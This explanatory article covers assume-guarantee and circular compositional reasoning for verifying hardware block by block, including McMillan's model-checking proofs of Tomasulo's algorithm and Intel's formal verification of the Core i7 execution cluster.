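# Assume-guarantee reasoning: verifying chips block by block, and whether AI systems can be verified the same way

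## How a design is verified in pieces

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for proving that a large system is correct by proving facts about its parts. For each part, engineers write down what they assume about its surroundings and what it must guarantee if those assumptions hold. They check each part separately, then use a proof rule to combine the results into a claim about the whole system. Computer scientists developed the idea in the early 1980s for programs that run in parallel. Hardware researchers adopted it in the 1990s because chip designs had become too large for the tools that check a whole design at once.

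### Blocks, interfaces and states

Engineers write a modern chip design in a hardware description language, a kind of programming language that describes circuitry. The text specifies which bits the chip stores and how each bit's value at the next tick of the clock depends on the bits stored now. Software later translates the text into gates and wires. The text divides the design into blocks, parts with defined input and output signals, such as a queue that holds messages or one stage of a processor's pipeline. A block's interface is the set of signals it shares with other blocks, which cannot access anything else inside it.

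Because the text fixes what may happen at each tick, a program can analyse it as mathematics. The state of a block is the setting of all its memory bits at one moment, and the text determines which states can follow. Model checking is an automatic search through these states. An engineer supplies the design and a property, for example that two units never drive the same wire at once, and the model checker works outward from the starting state until it has covered every reachable state. Either the property holds, or the tool returns a counterexample, which is a run of the design that ends in the failure. Păsăreanu (2012), in *Automated Compositional Verification*, shows both outcomes for a small program. Simulation covers only the runs that somebody thought of trying. Theorem proving, an older method than model checking, can handle richer designs and properties, but Qadeer (1999), in *Algorithms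 and Methodology for Scalable Model Checking*, judged it too manual and tedious for routine industrial use, since a person has to find most of the proof.

Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as blocks are joined, because the number of possible states multiplies, a problem called state explosion. A block with 40 memory bits has up to 2^40 states, about 1.1 trillion. A program that checked a billion states a second would finish in about eighteen minutes. Two such blocks joined together have 80 bits and up to 2^80 states, about 1.2 × 10^24, and the same program would need roughly 38 million years. Many of those states may never occur in practice, but the tool has to determine which.

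Symbolic model checkers can check larger systems because they represent whole sets of states as formulas and compute with those formulas instead of visiting states one by one. Grumberg and Long reported in *Model Checking and Modular Verification* that such tools could handle systems with 10^100 states or more, but that many realistic problems were still too large. Success depends on whether the formulas stay compact, and they often do not. In 1999 Qadeer used a far lower working figure of 50 to 100 one-bit state variables. Qadeer and colleagues wanted to verify VGI, a signal processor chip from the University of California, Berkeley, which contained 64 processors with about 800 such variables each. Tools have improved since, but every added bit still doubles the number of possible states.

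### Why a block fails when checked alone

The natural response is to check each block separately. Without the neighbouring blocks, the engineer has to decide what arrives at the block's inputs. The simplest choice is to leave the inputs free, so that the model checker tries every value at every tick. A property that passes this check holds whatever the neighbours do, but few useful properties pass. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (2000) observe in *Decomposing refinement proofs using assume-guarantee reasoning* that a component often meets its requirements only in the right context, with its inputs constrained.

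*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows why with the example of a queue that passes values along a channel by a handshake. The sender places a value on the wires and flips a signal bit, and the receiver takes the value and flips an acknowledgement bit. While the two bits differ, the sender must not change the value. A real queue reads the acknowledgement in one action and changes its outputs in another. If the receiver wrongly flips its bit between those two actions, the queue can change the value when the protocol forbids it. In physical hardware the result can be worse, because a circuit whose inputs change at a forbidden moment may become unstable and produce unpredictable outputs. The queue is not at fault, because its designer relied on the receiver following the protocol, and the free inputs include receivers that don't.

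A contract makes that reliance explicit. It consists of an assumption, which is what the component may rely on, and a guarantee, which is what the component must deliver as long as the assumption holds. For the queue, the assumption is that the surroundings follow the handshake, and the guarantee is that values come out in the order they went in and that the queue also follows the handshake. The model checker now ignores runs in which the surroundings break the handshake first. Somebody must still discharge the assumption, which means showing that the actual neighbours satisfy it.

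Abadi and Lamport's smallest working example has two processes that compute a greatest common divisor. One process holds a number *a*, the other a number *b*, and each subtracts the other's number from its own whenever its own is larger. In the ideal version, each comparison and subtraction happens in a single step. A more realistic version of the first process takes several steps. It copies *b* into a private register, compares *a* with the copy, and then subtracts the copy from *a*. This version is wrong if *b* can change at any time. Suppose *a* is 10 and *b* is 4, so the process copies 4. If *b* then drops to 3 before the subtraction, *a* becomes 6, but the ideal process would have produced 7.

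The fix is to assume that *b* does not change while *a* is larger than *b*. The second process satisfies this assumption because it changes *b* only when *b* is the larger number. The assumption includes just one fact about the neighbour and leaves out the rest of how it works. Abadi and Lamport expect that in larger designs the assumption will be much simpler than the neighbour's full description, and the method saves work only where they are right.

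### The simple rule

Write M1 and M2 for two components, P for the property wanted of the whole, and A for an assumption. The simple rule has two premises and a conclusion:

- M1 satisfies P under the assumption A.
- M2 satisfies A.
- Therefore M1 and M2 together satisfy P.

Any run of the joined system is also a possible run of both M1 and M2. A holds on that run by the second premise, so P holds on it by the first. P therefore holds on every run of the joined system. This argument requires that joining two components can rule out behaviours that each had alone but cannot create new ones. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) define composition this way in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, and note that most hardware description languages follow the same model.

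Checking the blocks separately can greatly reduce the number of states to search. Suppose M1 and M2 are the two 40-bit blocks from before, and keeping track of whether A holds takes three more bits. Checking each premise then means searching up to 2^43 states, which takes about two and a half hours at a billion states a second. Neither search has to cover the combined design's 2^80 states. The reduction is smaller when A is larger, and if A has to reproduce most of M2, the first search is nearly as hard as the original problem.

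### Two blocks that rely on each other

The simple rule requires M2 to satisfy A without assuming anything about M1. Blocks on a chip are seldom that independent. For example, a sender waits for a receiver's acknowledgement and the receiver waits for the sender's next value, so each one's correct behaviour depends on the other's.

Two registers are enough to show the difficulty. Registers *a* and *b* each hold one bit, and both start at 0. At every tick, each takes the other's previous value, so both stay at 0 forever. Yet when a model checker is run on *a* alone, with *b* as a free input, it finds a counterexample to "*a* is always 0", because if *b* is 1 at some tick, *a* is 1 at the next. The claim "*b* is always 0" fails for the same reason when *b* is checked alone, so an engineer who uses it as the assumption in the simple rule cannot prove the second premise.

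The circular rule gets past this by making each claim depend on the other's past. Let p1 and p2 be conditions that are true or false at any single tick, here "*a* is 0" and "*b* is 0". The rule reads:

- At every tick, M1 makes p1 true, provided that p2 was true at all earlier ticks.
- At every tick, M2 makes p2 true, provided that p1 was true at all earlier ticks.
- Therefore, when M1 and M2 run together, p1 and p2 are both true at every tick.

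The proof is by induction over time. At tick 0 there are no earlier ticks, so both provisos hold trivially and the premises imply that p1 and p2 are true. Now suppose p1 and p2 have been true at every tick up to and including *n*. Since p2 was true at every tick before *n* + 1, the first premise implies that p1 is true at *n* + 1. Since p1 was also true at every tick before *n* + 1, the second premise implies that p2 is true at *n* + 1. By induction, p1 and p2 are true at every tick.

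For the registers, each premise is a check on one register. Register *a* starts at 0 and then takes the value *b* had one tick earlier, so *a* is 0 as long as *b* has been 0 up to then. The same holds for *b* with the roles swapped. Neither check needs the joined system, and together they prove, by the rule, that both registers always stay 0, which can't be proved from either register alone.

Without the word "earlier", the rule would become "if M1 satisfies p1 assuming p2, and M2 satisfies p2 assuming p1, then both p1 and p2 hold", which is invalid. Maier gives a short counterexample in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*. The two components constrain nothing, and p1 and p2 are the same claim, which can be false. Each component satisfies the claim assuming the claim, but neither ensures that it is true.

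*Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) builds the delay into the meaning of a contract. If the surroundings satisfy the assumption through time *n*, the component must satisfy its guarantee through time *n* + 1. Abadi and Lamport's earlier work had used the plain logical form, "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds". In a note on the 1995 paper, they explain that they gave it up because it also permits a component to break its guarantee first, so long as its surroundings break the assumption later. The stricter contract makes the induction work, and it rules out no design that anyone could build, because a component could exploit the loophole only by predicting its neighbours' future failures.

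The circular rule is convenient but not essential. Namjoshi and Trefler show how to convert a proof by their circular rule into a proof by the simple one, and back. For the registers, the simple rule works with a subtler assumption about *a*: "*a* is 0 at any tick, provided that *b* was 0 at all earlier ticks." Register *a* satisfies this with no help, and given this assumption, register *b* keeps both values at 0. The induction is now in the assumption instead of the proof rule. Designers tend to find the circular form easier to use because it matches the back-and-forth of the protocols they write.

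### Safety and liveness

The induction works because if "*a* is always 0" fails, it fails at a definite tick, which isn't true of every property. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties of parallel programs into two kinds. A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens. In Lamport's example, a producer never adds a message to the buffer between it and a consumer when the buffer is full, and the consumer never takes one when it is empty. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, such as a program finishing. If a safety property fails, it does so after finitely many steps, and an engineer can point to the step. No finite run can refute a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later.

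Both kinds of property matter to a chip designer. A chip that never starts satisfies every safety property like the one about the buffer, so proving safety alone does not show that a design does anything useful.

The circular rule can fail for liveness properties, as the same two registers show. If the claims become "*a* is eventually 1" and "*b* is eventually 1", each register still meets its guarantee when it assumes the other's, because it becomes 1 a tick after the other does. Yet both registers stay at 0 for ever, so neither claim is true. In the safety case, one register would have had to leave 0 first, and it could not do so while the other was still at 0. The liveness claims fail without a first moment of failure. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission", and conclude that contracts compose most easily when the assumptions are safety properties.

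Engineers can partly avoid this problem by adding a time limit. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, but "every request gets an answer within twenty ticks" is a safety property, because any violation can be detected by the twenty-first tick. Somebody has to know the limit and keep it correct as the design changes. Circular proofs of liveness properties without such a limit need a further ordering to break the circle, which Kenneth McMillan's more general rule supplies.

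### Where the idea came from

By 1977 Susan Owicki, David Gries and Lamport had shown how to prove parallel programs correct, but their methods applied to completed programs. They required proving each finished component separately and then proving that the proofs did not interfere with each other. Cliff Jones thought this was an unacceptable way to develop software. His *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* objects that such a final test may expose a mistaken assumption after people have built further work on it. Jones had treated interference between parallel tasks in *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference* (1981). The later paper adds two statements to each component's specification from the start, which together form a contract. A "rely-condition" states the interference the component can expect, and a "guarantee-condition"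 states the interference it may cause. Jones made modest claims for the method, which did not yet deal with deadlock, where components wait on one another forever.

Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy reached a similar idea in 1981 for processes that exchange messages. Their theorem was the first known to Abadi and Lamport that could handle circular contracts for safety properties. That setting has no clock, so Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982), in *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, used induction on the number of messages sent instead of on time. For liveness, they used a different technique, similar to proofs that a program terminates.

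Amir Pnueli then brought in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what is always or eventually true, which model checkers can also use. The simple rule above follows the pattern of Pnueli's proofs as Grumberg and Long describe them. To cover liveness, Pnueli wrote contracts as plain implications, so the circular theorem no longer applied. Abadi and Lamport worked out when circular reasoning is valid in a series of papers. In *Composing Specifications* (1993), they start with two systems. One never sends a 1 unless it receives a 2, and the other never sends a 2 unless it receives a 1. They find that whether circular reasoning is valid depends on the precise kind of property involved.

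In 1994 they wrote that they had applied their theorem only to toy examples, and that they thought most practical work would not need its full generality. Five years later Qadeer reported the verification of VGI, the chip with 64 processors. The main step was to constrain the inputs of each component of the real design with the *specifications* of its neighbours, which can be far smaller than the neighbours themselves. Specifying and verifying the chip still took several people a few months of sustained effort. People had to write the simplified descriptions of neighbouring parts by hand, and Qadeer called the systematic use of such techniques "somewhat of a black art".

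### What a proof rule can reach

Logicians call a proof rule sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and complete if it can prove every true conclusion of the relevant kind. Soundness is indispensable because an unsound rule can certify a faulty chip. Incompleteness doesn't cause this problem, but it may leave an engineer unable to prove that a correct design is correct.

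Namjoshi and Trefler found that several circular rules in use were sound but incomplete, and their main counterexample is hardly larger than the two registers. It works like two jugglers, each with a left and a right hand, passing four tokens round a ring. At each tick, the token in the first juggler's left hand moves to the right hand, the one in the right hand moves to the second juggler's left hand, and so on. All four hands start full, so all four stay full. In particular, both left hands are always full.

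That last claim is true, but the circular rule cannot prove it using only the two conditions "the first left hand is full" and "the second left hand is full". What the first juggler's left hand holds next depends on the second juggler's right hand, and neither condition covers right hands. A model checker examining the first juggler alone can therefore consider a case where the second juggler's right hand is empty, and it reports a failure that can never occur in the real pair.

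The remedy is to let the engineer add helper conditions, here "the right hand is full" for each juggler. Namjoshi and Trefler prove that a rule that allows helper conditions is complete as well as sound. They also prove that the helper conditions need to mention only the signals that the two components share, as long as any assumption about the outside world concerns only those signals too. This makes precise the old engineering advice that a narrow interface makes a design easier to verify.

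Completeness guarantees that a proof exists, but that proof may be no smaller than a proof about the whole design. The simple rule is complete too, but the proof of this takes the assumption A to be a full description of the neighbour, which brings back the problem the method was meant to avoid. Maier shows that, under very general conditions, no sound circular rule can accept every valid case if its side condition, the check that excludes bad circles, never looks at both components together. This is compatible with Namjoshi and Trefler's result because they let the engineer invent helper conditions and Maier's standard does not. Maier describes the method as a trade in which the systems under analysis get simpler but a proof becomes harder to find, because somebody has to guess the right helper conditions.

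Chip designers can often accept that trade. The design text specifies what each block may do at every clock tick, the induction can proceed one tick at a time, and an interface usually carries few enough signals for a person to write down what should cross it. Engineers now want similar assurances for systems with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that keeps an aircraft on a taxiway or several language models that hand work to one another. Which conditions made the method sound for chips, and which of them do learned components fail to meet?

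## An out-of-order processor proved by model checking

Each block in the queue and the pair of registers always depends on the same neighbours, but in a processor that executes instructions out of order, the dependencies change from tick to tick because the program determines which parts have to wait for which. In *Verification of an Implementation of Tomasulo's Algorithm by Compositional Model Checking* (1998), McMillan used a model checker to prove such a design correct. The design is an arithmetic unit that uses a scheme Robert Tomasulo developed at IBM in 1967, and many modern processors use variants of that scheme. Werner Damm and Amir Pnueli had published a pencil-and-paper proof of a similar design the year before. McMillan's design was detailed enough for software to turn it into gates, and a computer checked every step of his proof.

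### One instruction's path

A simple processor finishes each instruction before it starts the next. If an addition needs a number that a slow earlier instruction has not yet produced, every later instruction waits too, even those that need neither result. Tomasulo's algorithm lets each instruction start as soon as its own inputs, called operands, are available.

Registers are a processor's small set of numbered storage cells. Suppose R1 holds 5, R2 holds 7 and R4 holds 10. A program adds R1 and R2 and puts the sum in R3, then adds R3 and R4 and puts that sum in R5. Each arriving instruction goes into a free reservation station, a slot that holds it until it can run. Suppose the first addition goes into station 7. Its sum won't be ready for several ticks, so the processor writes the tag 7 into R3 instead, which means that station 7 will supply the value.

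The second addition takes station 2. It copies the value 10 from R4, but it can copy only the tag 7 from R3, so it has to wait. Station 7 has both of its operands and sends them to the execution pipeline, the circuit that does the arithmetic. A few ticks later the sum, 12, comes back with the tag 7 on the result bus, a set of wires that reaches every register and station. Station 2 and R3 both hold that tag and replace it with 12, and station 7 becomes free. Station 2 can now send 12 and 10 to the pipeline, and the sum, 22, later returns with the tag 2 and goes into R5.

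If a later instruction has put its own tag into R5 in the meantime, no register stores the 22. This is correct because, in program order, the later instruction would have overwritten the 22. The unit also raises a stall signal when it cannot accept an instruction, for instance because the chosen station is full.

### Linking the design to its specification

The specification is a much simpler machine that executes each instruction completely on arrival, in program order, and may stall at any time. The aim is to prove that every output the real unit produces is one the simple machine could have produced.

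The two machines are awkward to compare partway through a program because the simple one is ahead. It has 12 in R3 while the real unit still has a tag there. McMillan dealt with this by adding memory that exists only for the proof. When an instruction enters a station, the proof copies the correct operands and result from the simple machine into a record attached to that station. Station 2's record would contain the operands 12 and 10 and the result 22 before the real unit had added anything. The tool checks that no part of the real design reads these records, so they cannot change how the design behaves.

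McMillan then wrote four refinement maps, which are statements linking parts of the implementation to the specification. The map for the stations has two halves with separate proofs, so there are five claims to check.

| Claim | What has to hold | What the check uses |
|---|---|---|
| Tags in registers | If register *i* holds tag *j*, then station *j* is full and its recorded result is the specification's value for register *i* | The circuits of register *i* and station *j* |
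| Tags in stations | If station *j* holds tag *k* for an operand, then station *k*'s recorded result equals station *j*'s recorded operand | Tags in registers; the circuits of stations *j* and *k* |
| Operand values | If station *j* holds a value for an operand, it equals the recorded operand | Register values, results on the bus, tags in stations; the circuit of station *j* |
| Results on the bus | If a value returns with tag *j*, it equals station *j*'s recorded result | Operand values; the circuits of station *j* and the execution pipeline; the specification's adder |
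| Register values | If register *i* holds a value, it is the specification's value | Results on the bus, tags in stations |

The claims about tags can be proved in sequence, but the remaining three depend on each other in a circle. An operand is correct if the register or bus that supplied it was correct, a result is correct if its operands were, and a register is correct if the result written into it was. The proof still works because following these dependencies around the circle leads to an earlier time. An operand now in a station came from a register or the bus at an earlier tick, and a result now on the bus came from operands that a station held earlier.

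### The general circular rule

Under the two-block rule, an engineer proving one claim can assume the other only at earlier ticks, which is too strict for most real circuits. A latch, which stores a bit, outputs what it received one tick earlier, but a gate responds within the same tick, so proving something about its output usually requires assuming something about its inputs at that tick. But if engineers could assume every other claim at the same tick when proving each one, they would be using the invalid rule again.

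McMillan's solution was to put the claims in an order, with no loops and no endless descent. The rule then reads:

- For each claim *p* and each tick *t*, show that *p* holds at *t*. The proof may assume that the claims below *p* hold up to and including *t*, and that all other claims, including *p* itself, hold up to *t* − 1.
- If every claim passes this check, all the claims hold at every tick.

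To see why the rule is sound, suppose some claim fails. Take the earliest tick at which any claim fails, and pick a claim that fails then and has no failing claim below it. Everything its check assumed is true, because all claims held at earlier ticks and the claims below it hold at this one. The check therefore guarantees that the claim holds at this tick, which is a contradiction.

McMillan, who wrote the model checker SMV, built the rule into it. SMV usually works out the order from the wiring. It lets a claim about one signal support a claim about another at the same tick only if a path of gates without a latch leads from the first signal to the second. If the wiring doesn't determine the order, the engineer has to declare it.

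The proof also needed McMillan's rule to allow many assumptions about the same signal, where earlier circular rules for clocked circuits allowed only one. An instruction entering a station may read any of sixteen registers, and each register's map gives its own statement about what the producing station's result should be. The check on tags in stations assumes all sixteen statements at once, so the model checker can treat each register as a separate case instead of examining all the registers together.

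### Why each check stays small

Each check includes the actual circuits of at most two registers or stations. The others become free inputs, limited only by the refinement maps that the check assumes.

The second addition illustrates the claim about tags in stations. It enters station 2 and reads R3, which holds tag 7. By the claim about tags in registers, station 7's recorded result is the correct value of R3, so the same value goes into station 2's record as the operand. The recorded result and the recorded operand stay equal for as long as station 2 holds the tag, because neither station changes until a result with tag 7 returns. SMV establishes the claim by searching the states of these two stations, without the other fourteen, so McMillan did not have to spell out this argument.

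McMillan reported a version with 32-bit data, 16 registers, 16 stations and one four-stage pipeline that did integer addition. The registers and stations together hold more than 1,500 bits of data, compared with Qadeer's working limit of 50 to 100 for a single check. SMV checked all the refinement maps and the unit's outputs in 92 seconds on a 266 MHz Pentium II.

Two further reductions made that possible. SMV treats each of the 32 data bits separately wherever it can. When a number moves from a register to a station, for example, no bit affects any other. SMV can't separate the bits in the pipeline, because addition carries from one bit to the next.

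The other reduction uses symmetry. The claim about tags in stations has one instance for each choice of two stations and one bit, or 16 × 16 × 32 = 8,192 instances. But the stations are interchangeable, so a proof for stations 0 and 1 also covers stations 5 and 11. SMV therefore needs to check only two instances, one in which the two stations are the same and one in which they are different.

This is valid only if the design treats the stations alike. SMV enforces this condition with a special data type for station numbers. A design may compare two such numbers or use one to select a station, but it may not refer to a particular station by number. Some parts of the unit have to break the symmetry, such as the logic that picks a station for a new instruction. The engineer marks those parts, and SMV stops using the symmetry in any check that depends on them.

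The design as McMillan first describes it fails its check. Suppose the second addition arrives at the tick when 12 is on the bus. R3 still holds the tag 7, so station 2 copies the tag and waits for a result that is gone by the next tick. When another instruction occupies station 7, its result will carry the same tag, and station 2 will take the wrong number. The design needed a bypass, which sends a value on the bus straight to an arriving instruction, and the proof needed one more line. The 92 seconds are for the corrected design.

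McMillan acknowledged the result's limits. Dividing the proof into claims about one or two parts took substantial human insight, although the proof text was shorter than the design. The processor could not handle exceptions, such as interrupts, arithmetic errors or wrongly predicted branches. The proof covered one fixed size, so a unit with 32 stations would need a new run. The specification allows stalling at any time, so a processor that always stalled would pass.

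### Any number of stations

McMillan removed the size limit a year later, in *Verification of Infinite State Systems by Compositional Model Checking* (1999). The new proof replaces the four maps with two main lemmas: the operands in the stations are correct, and the results on the bus are correct. The circular rule allows each lemma to be used in proving the other.

The proof of the operand lemma follows the path of one number through the machine. Some station *i* produces it, some register *j* may hold it, and some station *k* uses it. Each combination of *i*, *j* and *k* is a separate case, but symmetry again reduces them to two, one where *i* and *k* are the same station and one where they are different.

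Within a case, SMV needs to distinguish only three kinds of tag: *i*, *k* and "some other station". Comparing *i* with "other" gives "no". Comparing "other" with "other" gives "unknown", because these may be two different stations. Reading the contents of an "other" station also gives "unknown". If a claim comes out true despite these unknowns, it is true of a unit with any number of stations. If it comes out unknown, the check is inconclusive, and the engineer has to find a further lemma or keep more detail.

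McMillan treated arithmetic in a similar way. He replaced the adder with a lookup table for an arbitrary function and required only that the unit and its specification use the same table. The proof therefore holds for any operation on words of any length. It does not show that a particular adder or multiplier computes the right answer, which has to be verified separately.

With one execution unit, the proof broke down into 11 model-checking problems, none with more than 25 state variables, and took just under four seconds. Allowing any number of execution units required a third lemma, that no unit returns a result that a station expects from a different unit. This proof is also circular. A unit that broke the rule could cause others to break it later, so the check for each unit assumes that no unit has broken it before and shows that this unit is not the first to do so.

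McMillan wrote, debugged and verified the proof in about 70 minutes. That is close to a best case, since McMillan had written the tool and already verified the same design once. Debugging the design itself had taken far longer. Better evidence of the method's practical value is that the proof needed no changes when McMillan added a reorder buffer, which holds finished results and writes them to the registers in program order. The proof describes only the operands in the stations and the values and tags on the bus, and those still had the same meaning.

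### Results that eventually arrive

An engineer needs a liveness property to rule out a processor that always stalls or one that loses an instruction in a station forever. In *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999), McMillan proved that an instruction in any station eventually finishes. The proof again has two lemmas. The first is that every operand a station is waiting for eventually arrives, and the second is that every instruction in a station eventually returns its result. Each lemma depends on the other, because an instruction finishes only if its operands arrive, and those operands come from instructions that must themselves finish.

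If two registers are each guaranteed to become 1 eventually provided the other does, both could still stay at 0 forever. McMillan's proof avoids this problem by using induction on the tick at which an instruction enters its station, regardless of when its result arrives. The instruction that produces an operand always enters at least one tick before the instruction that uses it. So to prove that operands arrive for instructions that enter at tick *t*, it is enough to assume that instructions that entered by tick *t* − 1 return their results. The lemma about results can then use the lemma about operands for the same tick, since a delay in one of the two lemmas is enough to break the circularity.

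The same rule correctly rejects the two-register example. At tick 0 there are no earlier ticks, so a check on register *a* would have to show that *a* eventually becomes 1 without assuming anything about *b*, and nothing in the circuit ensures that.

The liveness proof also has to assume that the circuits that choose among waiting instructions are fair, meaning they do not pass over the same instruction forever. The proof consisted of five model-checking problems, each with at most 20 state variables, and took 3.2 seconds. It covers any number of registers, stations and execution units.

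### A machine-checked proof of the rule

All of this depends on the circular rule being sound, but McMillan had published only a sketch of the argument for it. Namjoshi and Trefler gave a more formal treatment, but John Rushby found it hard to read and thought it gave little intuition. He therefore proved the rule with PVS, a theorem prover, in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001).

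The final proof was only a few lines long, but Rushby's first attempt was long and difficult, and other groups had apparently spent months on similar efforts without success. The finished proof covers only the rule for two components. Rushby left the version for any number of components as future work, expecting it to be a technical exercise that would add little insight. The Tomasulo proof relies on that general version, including the ordering of claims within a single tick, so those parts still depended on McMillan's own argument. A proof of the rule also doesn't show that a particular program applies it correctly, and a later case covers its misuse in commercial tools.

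Rushby also gave an example of why engineers can't simply avoid circular dependencies. In the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant networks, the computers use a shared list of which computers are working to keep their clocks synchronised, and they use the synchronised clocks to maintain that list. Synchronisation in one round depends on the list from the round before, which depends on synchronisation in the round before that, so induction over time applies here too.

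### Who finds the lemmas

The running times understate the difficulty of these proofs because they exclude the work of deciding what to prove. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), a group at Berkeley, verified a smaller Tomasulo design in the same year as McMillan, using their own tool, Mocha. They had expected to combine known techniques, but reported in *You assume, we guarantee* that these did not offer "instant solutions". People had to write two kinds of additional description for the verification to succeed.

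An abstraction module is a short description of what an internal signal should contain, and it stands in for the circuit that computes the signal. The group showed why these modules matter by first trying to verify the output circuit of a three-stage pipeline without them. The check failed because the register file feeding that circuit could contain anything, so they added the real register file. It failed again because the register file's inputs could take any value, so they added the stage before it. When the check passed, it included the entire pipeline, so splitting the proof had gained them almost nothing.

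They then wrote abstraction modules, one of which describes an operand as the specification's current value for the source register. The real circuit has to search the pipeline for the latest value, but the neighbouring checks depend only on the value it finds. With a few such descriptions in place, every check was smaller than a check of the whole processor. McMillan's refinement maps do the same job.

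A witness module describes how the specification's hidden state follows from the implementation's state. This lets the checker compare the design with the specification step by step, instead of searching for a run of the specification that matches each run of the design. Adding a witness module or an abstraction module can also require adding one of the other kind. For example, one of the pipeline's abstraction modules refers to the specification's registers as they were some ticks ago, so it needs a delayed copy of them. That copy is new hidden state, which needs its own witness.

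Henzinger and colleagues could not finish checking a Tomasulo design with four registers, four stations and 67 bits of memory as a whole. The lemmas needed between 0 and 35 bits each, and all of them passed. The number of bits is only a rough guide to difficulty, because the same tool handled some lemmas about a communication protocol with 75 bits.

Jhala and McMillan (2001), in *Microarchitecture Verification by Compositional Model Checking*, asked whether the human effort becomes unmanageable as a processor becomes more realistic. Their processor guesses which way a branch in the program will go, starts executing instructions on that guess, and cancels them if the guess is wrong. The specification never executes the wrongly guessed instructions, so there are no correct values to record for them. Jhala and McMillan added a bit, used only in the proof, that marks these instructions as "shadowed".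 They then proved that the processor never cancels an unshadowed instruction and never makes the result of a shadowed one permanent.

They found these two lemmas through failed checks. In one counterexample, an instruction outside the two stations under examination cancelled work that it should have left alone, so they added a lemma to exclude this. In the next, a shadowed instruction overwrote a register, so they added the other lemma. Elsewhere, the natural argument involved three stations at once. Checking it required too much computation, so they had to find an intermediate lemma that needed only two.

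The proof grew from 5,700 bytes for a simple in-order processor to 7,000 with Tomasulo's algorithm, 13,000 with branch prediction and 18,000 with a buffer that reorders memory accesses. The final proof was slightly shorter than the design and its specification. Sawada and Hunt had verified a comparable processor with a theorem prover, and their proof took about 1.9 million bytes and some 4,000 lemmas, compared with roughly 18 lemmas here. About half of Sawada and Hunt's proof described which states the processor can reach, which a model checker computes automatically. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the shorter proof, because Sawada and Hunt's processor handled external interrupts, which Jhala and McMillan left out, and because a proof's length is an imperfect measure of the effort it took.

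By 2026 language models had taken over much of that work. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA*, verified a design in which out-of-order cores share one memory, for any number of cores and any buffer size. They used a theorem prover instead of a model checker, but they also divided the problem. They described a simpler core that executes one instruction at a time, proved that the real core matches it, and then used only the simpler description to reason about many cores. The proof covers only safety, and it assumes how the memory behaves, so it does not cover caches.

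Lee and Kang designed the initial specifications and invariants, and Claude and Codex agents wrote most of the proof. One agent found that a specification of the out-of-order core allowed behaviour that the simple core forbids, and proposed the correct fix. On another task, an agent made certain writes to memory take effect in the wrong order, and Lee and Kang had to suggest a different approach. The agents were free to change helper lemmas, because those do not affect what the final theorem means, but a person had to approve any change to the agreed design or its specifications.

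## The Intel Core i7 execution cluster and the levels of a commercial chip

Researchers wrote most of the processors in those proofs in order to verify them. A commercial processor is far bigger, and hundreds of engineers keep changing it during verification. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how Intel replaced most testing with proof for one large part of such a processor.

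### Units, clusters and the full chip

Intel divides each processor core into four clusters. The front-end cluster fetches a program's instructions and translates them into microinstructions, the simpler steps that the hardware carries out. The out-of-order cluster schedules the microinstructions, the execution cluster does the computing, and the memory cluster handles loads and stores. Each cluster consists of smaller blocks called units, such as the floating-point unit, and its design text usually runs to a few hundred thousand lines. The full chip contains several cores and the logic that connects them to each other and to memory.

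Intel normally tests these levels by simulation. In cluster simulation, a test program imitates the neighbours of a single cluster. This is the main method before manufacture, because it runs much faster than full-chip simulation and makes it easier to create a particular situation. Full-chip simulation runs all the clusters together and compares the outcome with that of a simpler simulator of the instruction set. In what they call coverage-driven testing, engineers list the situations they consider interesting and run random inputs until most have occurred, hoping that the inputs will also produce interesting situations they did not list.

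Testing at both the cluster and full-chip levels finds many bugs. On the Pentium 4, an earlier Intel processor, engineers recorded 7,855 logic bugs before manufacture. Cluster tests found 3,411 of them and full-chip tests found 2,398. Reading the code found 1,554, and formal verification and several minor methods found the remaining 492.

Neither kind of simulation can be exhaustive. An instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs, about 1.5 × 10^48. A full-chip simulation of the Core i7 ran at two or three clock ticks a second, while the finished chip ran at 2.66 billion. At that rate, one simulation would take roughly 30 to 40 years to reproduce a second of the chip's work. Intel's server farm ran many simulations in parallel, but Kaivola and colleagues estimate that together they covered no more than a few minutes of operation.

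### Proving one microinstruction at a time

The Core i7's execution cluster carries out more than 2,700 microinstructions and serves two program threads at once. Three of its six units do arithmetic and related operations on whole numbers, on packed groups of whole numbers, and on floating-point numbers. The other three calculate memory addresses, carry out jumps, and exchange data with the memory cluster. Intel had been proving floating-point circuits correct since the Pentium Pro, usually in addition to testing. But for this cluster, engineers dropped coverage-driven testing and kept simulation for early basic checks and a moderate amount of stress testing.

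They divided the main proof into a separate task for each combination of microinstruction and port, the entry point through which a microinstruction reaches its unit. They ran each task on the design of the whole cluster. Intel had moved from verifying individual units to verifying whole clusters on the Pentium 4, because clusters were the smallest parts with clean, well-documented interfaces.

The tool used symbolic simulation, which runs the circuit on symbols instead of specific bit values. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, illustrate it with a small arithmetic unit that combines two eight-bit inputs with a bitwise OR. At the tick when the operation starts, the engineer labels the input bits *a*0 to *a*7 and *b*0 to *b*7. Two ticks later, the lowest output bit should carry the formula "*a*0 or *b*0", and so on up to the eighth bit.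 One run therefore covers all 65,536 pairs of inputs. The data inputs at all other ticks get the value X, meaning "unknown". If the output formulas contain no X, the result does not depend on those inputs.

This method can handle a whole cluster because it follows one operation for a fixed number of ticks instead of searching all the reachable states. Most microinstructions needed only one run. Engineers had to split floating-point addition into cases and break multiplication and division into successive steps.

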